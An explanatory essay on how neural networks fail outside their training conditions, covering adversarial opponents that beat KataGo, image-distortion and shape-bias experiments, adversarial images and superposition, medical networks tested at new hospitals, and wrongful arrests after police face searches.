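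The 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level during training. The resulting program went for coins placed anywhere, including parts of the level where it had never seen one. This suggests that training data need not cover every situation a program will meet, as long as they separate the intended goal from the obvious alternative, which someone has to notice first.

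### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In the Atari and CoinRun tests, researchers choose what to change. Training an opponent automates that choice, and the opponent can still follow the rules of the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to play against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did.

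Their method resembles self-play, with some important differences:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, and training adjusts only the attacker.
2. When the attacker searches ahead, it asks KataGo's own network how KataGo would reply. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.
3. Training begins with an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions and then to versions that search more deeply.

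The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

They trained a second attacker against this repaired version, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

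The original KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players when it searches 4,096 steps per move, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

This attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker. As in rock-paper-scissors, the players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. The result is evidence of brittleness because KataGo lost to a style of play that ordinary club players could handle, rather than to a stronger player.

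Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. In *David beats Go-liath*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, cites a Financial Times report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games.

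Other people have used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo. The trained attacker transferred much less well without adjustment, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

Marcus concludes that nobody can be sure such systems really extend what they know to new circumstances. His warning that there is no guarantee is fair, but KataGo can handle positions it has not seen before. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nearly every serious game soon reaches a new one, and KataGo plays almost all of them better than any person. However, its play fails abruptly in at least one kind of position.

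### Retraining and other defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its test games, even with KataGo searching only 32 steps per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring while KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

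In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the attacks against later versions and tested two defences of their own. The table shows how often the attackers won. Each row after the second involves a different attacker, so the numbers are not a precise ranking of the defences.

| Version of KataGo, or defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
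|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attacker exploited a weakness that did not involve a ring. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from recapturing a stone. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but did less well when KataGo searched further. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues still found an attacker that used a larger ring and won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

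For the first defence they designed themselves, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers with only modest search. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The defence still helped somewhat, since the attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

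The second defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that the network might evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but an attacker beat it with a ring in 78% of games, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely reach positions where misjudging a ring would lose it the game.

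Retraining seems to have taught KataGo to handle particular rings but not rings in general. To a person, the variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. The defences did make attacks require more computing power, and training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding those attacks is the bottleneck, since in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone attacks it.

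More recent work has had some success in much smaller games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses a problem in games where players can gain by cooperating. An attacker trying only to lower its partner's score can sabotage the game, which reveals nothing about the partner's skill. The paper's method prevents this self-sabotage, and some of the programs trained against the resulting attackers scored well against new attacks. The problem does not arise in Go, where one player's loss is always the other's gain, so it is unclear whether the method would help KataGo.

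### Worst cases and ordinary strength

KataGo's defeats do not mean that it was never superhuman. A rating or a match measures average results against the opponents a player actually meets, while an attacker searches for the single opponent that does best against it. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its ordinary games but only 3% of games against the ring attack. If one opponent in 10,000 happens to use the attack, its overall win rate is

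0.9999 × 99% + 0.0001 × 3% = 98.99%

A normal series of games would not reveal the difference. If every opponent uses the attack, the program wins 3% of its games. Whether this win rate or the one from normal games matters more depends on who is playing against it.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Training their ring attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once the method was public, a good amateur could learn it, and a weakness that had rarely mattered became easy to exploit.

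People have never faced an equivalent test, because nobody can stop a champion from learning while training an opponent against them. It is therefore hard to know what weaknesses such a search would find. A champion who kept losing to the same trick would presumably adapt, but the copy of KataGo under attack could not. The fairest comparison is how people and KataGo handle the same positions, and KataGo clearly does worse, since amateurs defend the rings of stones that it loses.

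A search can also miss weaknesses, so a failed attack does not prove that a system has none. During the nine rounds of retraining, three intermediate versions seemed to hold up well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat every version. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

Some tests search for difficult situations instead of difficult opponents. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes one for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas, makes small changes to the starting positions in each, and keeps those from which another program does much better than TiZero. Comparing the two programs helps avoid counting a hopeless position as a weakness. The result is a map of where TiZero plays badly, including some offside situations. The map does not show how often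 those positions come up in a match, so somebody would have to count them in real games.

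## Tests that change the picture

Researchers can alter a photograph in small, measured steps without changing its correct label. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when the contrast is reduced. If people and networks classify the same altered photographs, researchers can compare how fast each loses accuracy. They can also train a network on one kind of alteration and test whether this improves its accuracy on others.

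### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), tested twelve kinds of change to images, including blur, rotation, lower contrast and random noise. They collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory, but most of the twelve experiments had only five or six participants.

The task was to sort each picture into one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The broad categories removed a handicap people had on ImageNet, where they needed to know breeds of dog. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise. Standard networks process a picture in a single pass, and the short display was meant to keep people's brains from doing much more than that. The time limit probably lowered the human scores.

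Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did slightly better at low contrast, and much better with noise, blur and rotated pictures. As the pictures got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly chose the same few. Under heavy noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues described, but the networks did not simply default to the most common category. Their most frequent answers varied with the distortion, and the make-up of the training data did not fully explain them.

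None of these networks had trained on distorted pictures. Geirhos and his co-authors therefore trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single kind of distortion. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The table shows the percentage of pictures that people and some of the networks sorted correctly at a medium level of difficulty.

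| Test pictures | People | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on this distortion | Network trained on uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour photographs | 88.5 | 96.7 | – | 8.1 |
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 | 29.0 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 | 8.0 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1 | 79.4 | 6.2 |

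Each specialised network beat people on its own distortion, usually by a wide margin. But the network that scored 80.3% on uniform noise performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and the one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 10.2% on uniform noise. Informal comparisons suggested that people probably find the two about equally hard, though the researchers had no formal human results for salt-and-pepper noise.

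The network trained on uniform noise also failed on ordinary colour photographs, which people and other networks found easy. Its training images were all greyscale, with contrast reduced to 30% before the noise was added, so although it had learned to handle this noise, clear colour photographs were outside its training distribution.

Training on more distortions at once avoided that loss, but it did very little for a distortion left out of the training. One network learned from eight kinds of picture, including ordinary colour photographs and salt-and-pepper noise. It scored between 75% and 96% on all eight, and above people on every one for which there were human scores. It scored only 11% on uniform noise, the one kind left out. A similar network that had trained on uniform noise but not on salt-and-pepper noise scored 14% on salt-and-pepper noise.

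Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of distortions, one of which was always uniform noise. These networks did somewhat better than the single-distortion networks, even on a few distortions they had not trained on. But they had trained for twice as long, and a network trained only on uniform noise also improved with longer training.

The paper concludes that training on every distortion can't solve the problem, because the possible distortions are endless. Its human results suggest that a better solution exists, since people coped with many distortions they had presumably never seen in that exact form. But those people had spent decades looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, while the networks learned from about a fifth of ImageNet. The experiment is strong evidence that, in networks of this size and training, practice on one distortion does not carry over to another.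 It does not show how training on a much larger and more varied collection of photographs would change that result.

### Texture against shape

Noise disrupts the fine detail of a surface but leaves the outline of a large object mostly recognisable. A network that relies on surface detail should therefore lose more accuracy under noise than a person who relies on outlines. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. Part of the argument was that networks restricted to small patches of a photograph could still do well on ImageNet, so high accuracy need not depend on recognising an object's overall shape.

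A cue-conflict picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People say it is a cat. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) reports that four networks tended to name the object that matched the texture. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told the magazine that this preference made sense because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and a network's first layers detect local features. His explanation is consistent with the theoretical result that a model favours whichever cue gives the larger signal.

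Researchers usually summarise such tests with a figure called shape bias:

shape bias = answers matching the shape / answers matching either the shape or the texture

Shape bias can mislead because it leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that when pictures had no shading or other depth cues, the answers of five leading networks matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore 35/62, or about 56%, which would suggest a mild preference for shape, but about 38% of their answers matched neither cue. People asked to name the shape were right 87% of the time.

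The people had an advantage because they, unlike the networks, were told which cue to use. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the networks would still score only about 61% if either the shape or the texture counted as a correct answer. Their main problem was difficulty recognising a shape with the wrong surface, rather than a preference for texture.

Networks may have trouble recognizing objects by shape because they detect short stretches of edge, such as the curve of an ear, without registering how the stretches fit together. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) first tested the network VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of them, and on average it ranked the shape's label 209th. It relied on shape more for manufactured objects than for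 animals.

In a later experiment in the same work, the researchers rearranged the parts of silhouettes while keeping their local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When the researchers instead altered the local edges and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier result in which networks recognised about 40% of plain silhouettes, so they can make some use of outlines.

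Similar differences appear when objects have no texture. The Santa Fe Institute's 2026 paper *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way* describes tests with objects made only of points in space. People still recognised the objects when the points were sparse or the local geometry was distorted, but did much worse when the parts were scrambled. A transformer behaved more like people than a convolution-based network did.

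### More than 200 networks and a silhouette

The broadest recent test of this kind comes from Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University, who published it in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. They compared people with more than 200 deep networks of widely varying design and training, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. The team started from 240 pictures in 48 everyday categories and altered them in several ways:

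- Solid black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Isolated patterns, such as a patch of fur, kept the texture and removed the outline.
- Pictures filled with many small copies of objects kept the inner details but broke up the usual overall outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently performed worse than people.

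The number of networks makes it unlikely that the result depends on one unlucky design, but it does not explain why they failed. A black silhouette differs from a photograph in more than texture. People have had practice with shadows, road signs and pictograms, while networks trained mostly on photographs may have had very little. Training some of the networks on silhouettes of other objects, much as Geirhos and his co-authors did with noise, would help to show whether they lack practice or cannot use overall shape.

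Two studies from 2025 suggest that training matters a great deal. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* broke the outlines of objects into fragments and compared 50 people with more than 1,000 models. Most models barely beat chance, but those trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy. That is several thousand times the number in ImageNet, so people seem to learn to join up fragments from far fewer images.

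*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instead changed the order of training. Human babies begin with blurred vision and poor sensitivity to contrast and colour, and the method shows a network images that improve in a similar way during training. One version, trained on at most 1.5 million images, came close to human shape bias with a modest loss of accuracy. The human shape bias used for comparison was 88%, the average for children aged four to six, which the paper treats as a lower bound for people.

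Deep networks therefore do not have a built-in preference for texture. But a network with high shape bias does not necessarily match human accuracy on silhouettes, because it could choose shape whenever it recognised either cue and still fail to recognise most shapes. Researchers would need to run Kato and He's test on networks trained with the best versions of both methods before anyone could say that the methods had closed the gap.

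### Faces with too few pixels

Low-resolution photographs are a useful check on comparisons of this kind, because people fail on them too. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to decide whether a clear photograph of a face and a low-resolution one showed the same person. The researchers chose 320 difficult pairs from police mugshots of men, and reduced the resolution in steps from 30 pixels between the pupils to 5.

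With 10 pixels between the pupils, people were right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. With 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time. Difficult pairs may partly explain the score below 50%, since two people who look alike, or two dissimilar pictures of the same person, can lead people to the wrong answer.

People did not seem to notice how badly they were doing. Their average confidence was 77% at 10 pixels and 70.7% at 5. A human reviewer might therefore be willing to judge a picture as tiny as the one in Grother's example.

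Training in face comparison does not fully make up for poor image quality. In an earlier experiment cited by Merino and colleagues, forensic experts were right 94% to 99% of the time on the clearest surveillance pictures but only 45% to 54% of the time on the poorest.

The 2025 study did not test networks on the same pairs, so it cannot show whether people or networks fail first. It cites forensic guidance that automated systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. Some systems will work below that range, since the minimum depends on the algorithm. But a network's wrong answer at 5 or 10 pixels would not count as brittleness, because people fail at that resolution too.

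This affects police searches, in which a person reviews the candidates that the system returns. Merino and colleagues point out that the reviewer may limit the accuracy of the whole process when the original photograph has very few pixels. Adding a person helped in the tests by Phillips and colleagues, but is a much weaker safeguard when the photograph contains too little information for either the person or the network.

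### Adversarial images

In all the tests so far, researchers chose changes without regard to any particular network's weaknesses. To make an adversarial image, someone typically starts with a picture that a network classifies correctly and searches for an alteration, often too small for a person to see, that makes the network misclassify it.

Altered images can mislead essentially all neural networks, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The alterations usually look like meaningless noise when magnified. Yet an image made to mislead one network often misleads another trained separately, so the cause cannot be a random flaw in one set of weights.

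People may share some of the networks' responses to adversarial images without being aware of it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) tested this by asking people to label several kinds of adversarial images. For some well-known methods of making these images, people's choices did not agree with the networks' at all. People did not seem to use whatever the networks were responding to in those images.

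Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks respond to real but fragile features, which are patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered pictures until a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network answered "cat" and then labelled "cat". To a person, all the labels were wrong, yet a new network trained on these pictures learned to classify unaltered photographs correctly. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real objects.

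On this view, fragile features lower the loss and help classify held-out photographs, as the grass behind a cow does. People can think of testing the network with a cow on a beach because they can see the grass, but they wouldn't think of a test for a pattern they can't see.

Gorton and Lewis, of the AI company Goodfire, attribute more of the brittleness to how a network stores its features. In their account, a feature is anything the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, and it corresponds to a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer of 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then adds a little false signal to the ones it overlaps.

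Suppose "wheel" overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each. An ordinary picture contains three of them at full strength, so the false signal for "wheel" is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.4. But an alteration that raises all 100 features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, which is well over that threshold. The network now registers a wheel, although no single feature changed much. Later layers receive that error as input, and the same thing can happen there.

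To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were, since rare features can share units with less interference. In general, networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to small adversarial changes. The one clear exception was when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

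They also ran the experiment in reverse by training the small networks on deliberately altered inputs. This adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large after adversarial training as without it.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody knows the full list of features in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure its superposition or test the effect of changing it. Instead they took versions of ResNet18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet, and used a second network to break down their internal activity into features. This worked better on the versions with more adversarial training, as it should if those have less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but adversarial training may change a network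 in ways that nobody has thought of yet.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and might be the main one, though their title makes a stronger claim. The two accounts are compatible because overlapping features can also be useful, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain the experiment with the wrong labels. Both accounts can explain why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, either because the network loses fragile but informative patterns or because it has room for fewer features. But they suggest different remedies. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, a larger network would be even more likely to learn them, whereas if superposition is the main cause, a better way of storing features could help without losing information.

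### From chosen distortions to ordinary photographs

An adversarial image shows that a failure is possible, and a noise test shows how bad it is at one setting. Neither shows how often users will encounter the failure, which matters here as much as it did for the ring attack on KataGo. In the experiment with 16 categories, the network trained on ordinary photographs would still be right 95.9% of the time if one picture in a hundred had very low contrast. If a camera were in thick fog half the time, the network's accuracy could be nearer 55%.

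Benchmarks built from distortions have the same limitation. ImageNet-C, released in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's photographs at five levels of severity, and D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated pictures from it. Averaging over the 15 kinds gives snow and digital compression equal weight, which suits few real cameras. Each picture also has only one corruption, but a photograph taken at night from a moving car may be dark, noisy and blurred at once.

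ObjectNet, from the same year, used new photographs instead of digitally damaged ones. Its creators asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own test. Networks trained on much broader data, such as OpenAI's CLIP, have since recovered a large part of that loss. Because the angles were chosen to be difficult, the drop is better evidence of what networks had learned from ImageNet than of how often they would fail in a typical kitchen.

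For ImageNetV2, also from 2019, researchers at Berkeley collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Networks still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these than on the original test, although those that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. Slightly harder photographs probably explain part of the drop. But when Shankar and colleagues gave both sets to the five people they had trained, the people scored the same on each, while every network did worse on the new photographs.

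## Failures and accuracy drops in real use

ImageNetV2 was built to resemble ImageNet, but hospitals and police forces have no reason to match the data a network was trained on. They use different cameras, see different people and change their routines, so the data shifts in several ways at once, and nobody has chosen or measured those shifts in advance.

### Testing a network at another hospital

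In medicine, internal validation tests a network on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on patients from other hospitals. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how much worse the network performs at a new hospital.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran both kinds of test on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image classifier to find signs of pneumonia, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The scores are AUCs, as in the face tests, but here each pair is one X-ray with pneumonia and one without.

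| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The two exceptions were in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia.

The score of 0.931 seems to show that pooling the data produced a much better network. But the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It probably gained the rest by telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one does surprisingly well. In round numbers, Mount Sinai supplied 90% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined test set, and NIH supplied 80% of the others. For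 a random pair with one of each:

- The pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- Both are from the same hospital in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases. The rule gives them a tie, which counts as half.

The AUC is therefore about 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 with the exact numbers. Pooling may still have helped, since the combined network also scored highest of the three in Indiana, but 39 cases are too few to be sure.

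The network was not told which hospital an X-ray came from, but the image contained enough information to identify it. A second network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because most other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

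To test whether pneumonia networks use these clues to the hospital, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 but the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641, because the network had used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

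External validation can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and in the NIH's collection many X-rays of collapsed lungs already show the tube. A network that learned to look for tubes might do well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

### Medical networks in 2026

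Recent networks still tend to do worse in new places, though their performance drops less on some measures than on others. In *Finding Holes*, Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues (2026) trained a deep network to detect cribriform growth, a sieve-like pattern of cancer cells, in prostate biopsies. Doctors who find this pattern advise against merely monitoring the tumour. On 88 slides from one of the sources used in training, the network agreed with nine expert pathologists more closely than any of the nine agreed with the others. Its average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66, while theirs ranged from 0.35 to 0.62.

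The researchers then froze the network and tested it on slides from Japan, Poland and Switzerland. Its sensitivity, the share of cribriform slides it flagged, was 90%, compared with 92% in internal validation. Its specificity, the share of other slides it correctly cleared, fell from 93% to 70%. Its agreement with the reference pathologists, measured by kappa, fell from 0.81 to 0.55.

Much of this loss may come from the cut-off rather than from what the network had learned to detect. On the Japanese slides, it flagged every cribriform case but also about half of the others. Its AUC was 0.92, so it still ranked the slides well, and a higher cut-off would have removed many of the false alarms. Choosing that cut-off requires some labelled slides from the new laboratory but no retraining. On the Swiss slides, the old cut-off worked better, with a specificity of 96%, although the network missed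 3 of the 11 cribriform cases.

The test was also harder in some ways. Szolnoky and colleagues point out that pathologists had preselected suspicious slides for several test sets, which left many difficult cases among the negatives. Where the reference pathologists marked borderline cases, these made up 38% of the false alarms. A different pathologist labelled each of the three external sets, and experts often disagree about this pattern.

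Several conditions often change at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN* (2026) took a network trained on cancers of the mouth and throat and tested it on cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The tissue, the magnification, the scanner and the method of cutting slides into small images had all changed, so the researchers could not tell how much each contributed to the result.

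Other networks remain useful but lose much of their advantage. *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a deep-learning tool that erases metal implants from spinal X-rays and fills in the bone behind them, so that software can measure the angle between two vertebrae. In internal tests, the tool cut the average error from about 16 degrees to 4.7. At another institution, it cut the error from about 14 degrees to just under 10, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

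A network can lose accuracy even within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which extended almost a year later into the pandemic.

### Networks that held up, and how common the drops are

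Some networks lose little accuracy on external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) includes a commercial deep-learning system that looks for prostate cancer in MRI scans. Its sensitivity was 96% on internal data and 95% on external data, its specificity was 68% and 67%, and its AUC was 0.95 and 0.91. The developers had used data from several centres, which may have helped. *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* (2026) reports that a network for outlining diseased areas of the lung did about as well on patients from an outside hospital. Its results were similar on scanners from three manufacturers, though the groups were small.

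Networks that detect eye disease can also perform well on data from new sources. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) pooled studies of networks that detect macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people, from photographs of the retina. The nine studies with external validation had an average sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 94%, compared with 90% and 91% in the five without it. The two groups of studies tested different networks, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy any one network lost on data from a new source.

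Across the six systems that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, the median fall in AUC was only about 0.03. The largest change was in a network for finding neck fractures, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older patients. An earlier review that they cite found that 81% of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology did worse on external data, and that nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more in AUC.

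Both reviews could include only externally tested networks. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 records and rejected 211 for lacking external validation. *Performance of MRI-based deep learning models* (2026), which pooled results on a type of breast cancer, had to rely on internal validation for all nine of its patient groups. Two of its studies had used external patients but had not published enough detail for those patients to be included. All six studies in the 2025 review used stored scans, so they can't show how often a network misleads a doctor treating a patient.

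### Wrongful arrests after face searches

Researchers can count right and wrong answers on stored scans, but much of the public evidence on police face searches consists of individual cases that went wrong. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) names nine people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken choice from a photo line-up. One of them, Trevis Williams of New York, spent days in jail, which a 2025 news report cited in the paper blames on a blurry surveillance picture and a faulty match. The paper's sources on three others, Robert Dillon, Beau Burgess and Jalil Richardson, date from 2026. A 2026 list by the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil-rights group, includes more than a dozen such arrests.

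These cases show that face searches contribute to wrongful arrests, but not how often. Measuring the rate would require knowing how many searches police run, how many lead to the right person, and how many wrongful arrests never become public. Argueta and colleagues also do not identify the software used in each case, so the list is evidence about police face searches in general, not about a particular network.

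A typical search begins with a picture of the culprit, often from a surveillance camera. The software ranks the photographs in a database by their similarity to that picture, and an examiner may choose one from the top of the list. Police then show a witness a photograph of that person along with photographs of several people the police know to be innocent.

Before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, face-recognition software searched a database of about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates. An examiner picked Williams's outdated driving-licence photograph, which the software had ranked ninth for similarity.

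In another Detroit case, face recognition software matched a frame of surveillance video to an old police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. Police then used an old driving-licence photograph of her in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit had not mentioned a pregnancy. The charges against her were dismissed.

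Whether the network made a mistake in such a case depends partly on whether the culprit was in the database. If the culprit was there and the software ranked a stranger higher, the software was wrong, perhaps because the source picture was too poor. Otherwise, everyone on the list was innocent, and the software worked as intended by putting the most similar face first, but it was a mistake to treat that face as an identification.

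### How many false matches get past a reviewer

A search of a larger database will match more strangers by chance. The table shows the false match rate multiplied by the 49 million photographs in the Williams case, at four settings. The settings come from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people catch the errors of four commercial face-recognition algorithms. The last column gives the share of false matches that reviewers accepted, among pairs of faces that pass at that setting but not at the next stricter one.

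| False match rate | Strangers expected to match | False matches that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,900 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 490 | 21% |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | not tested |

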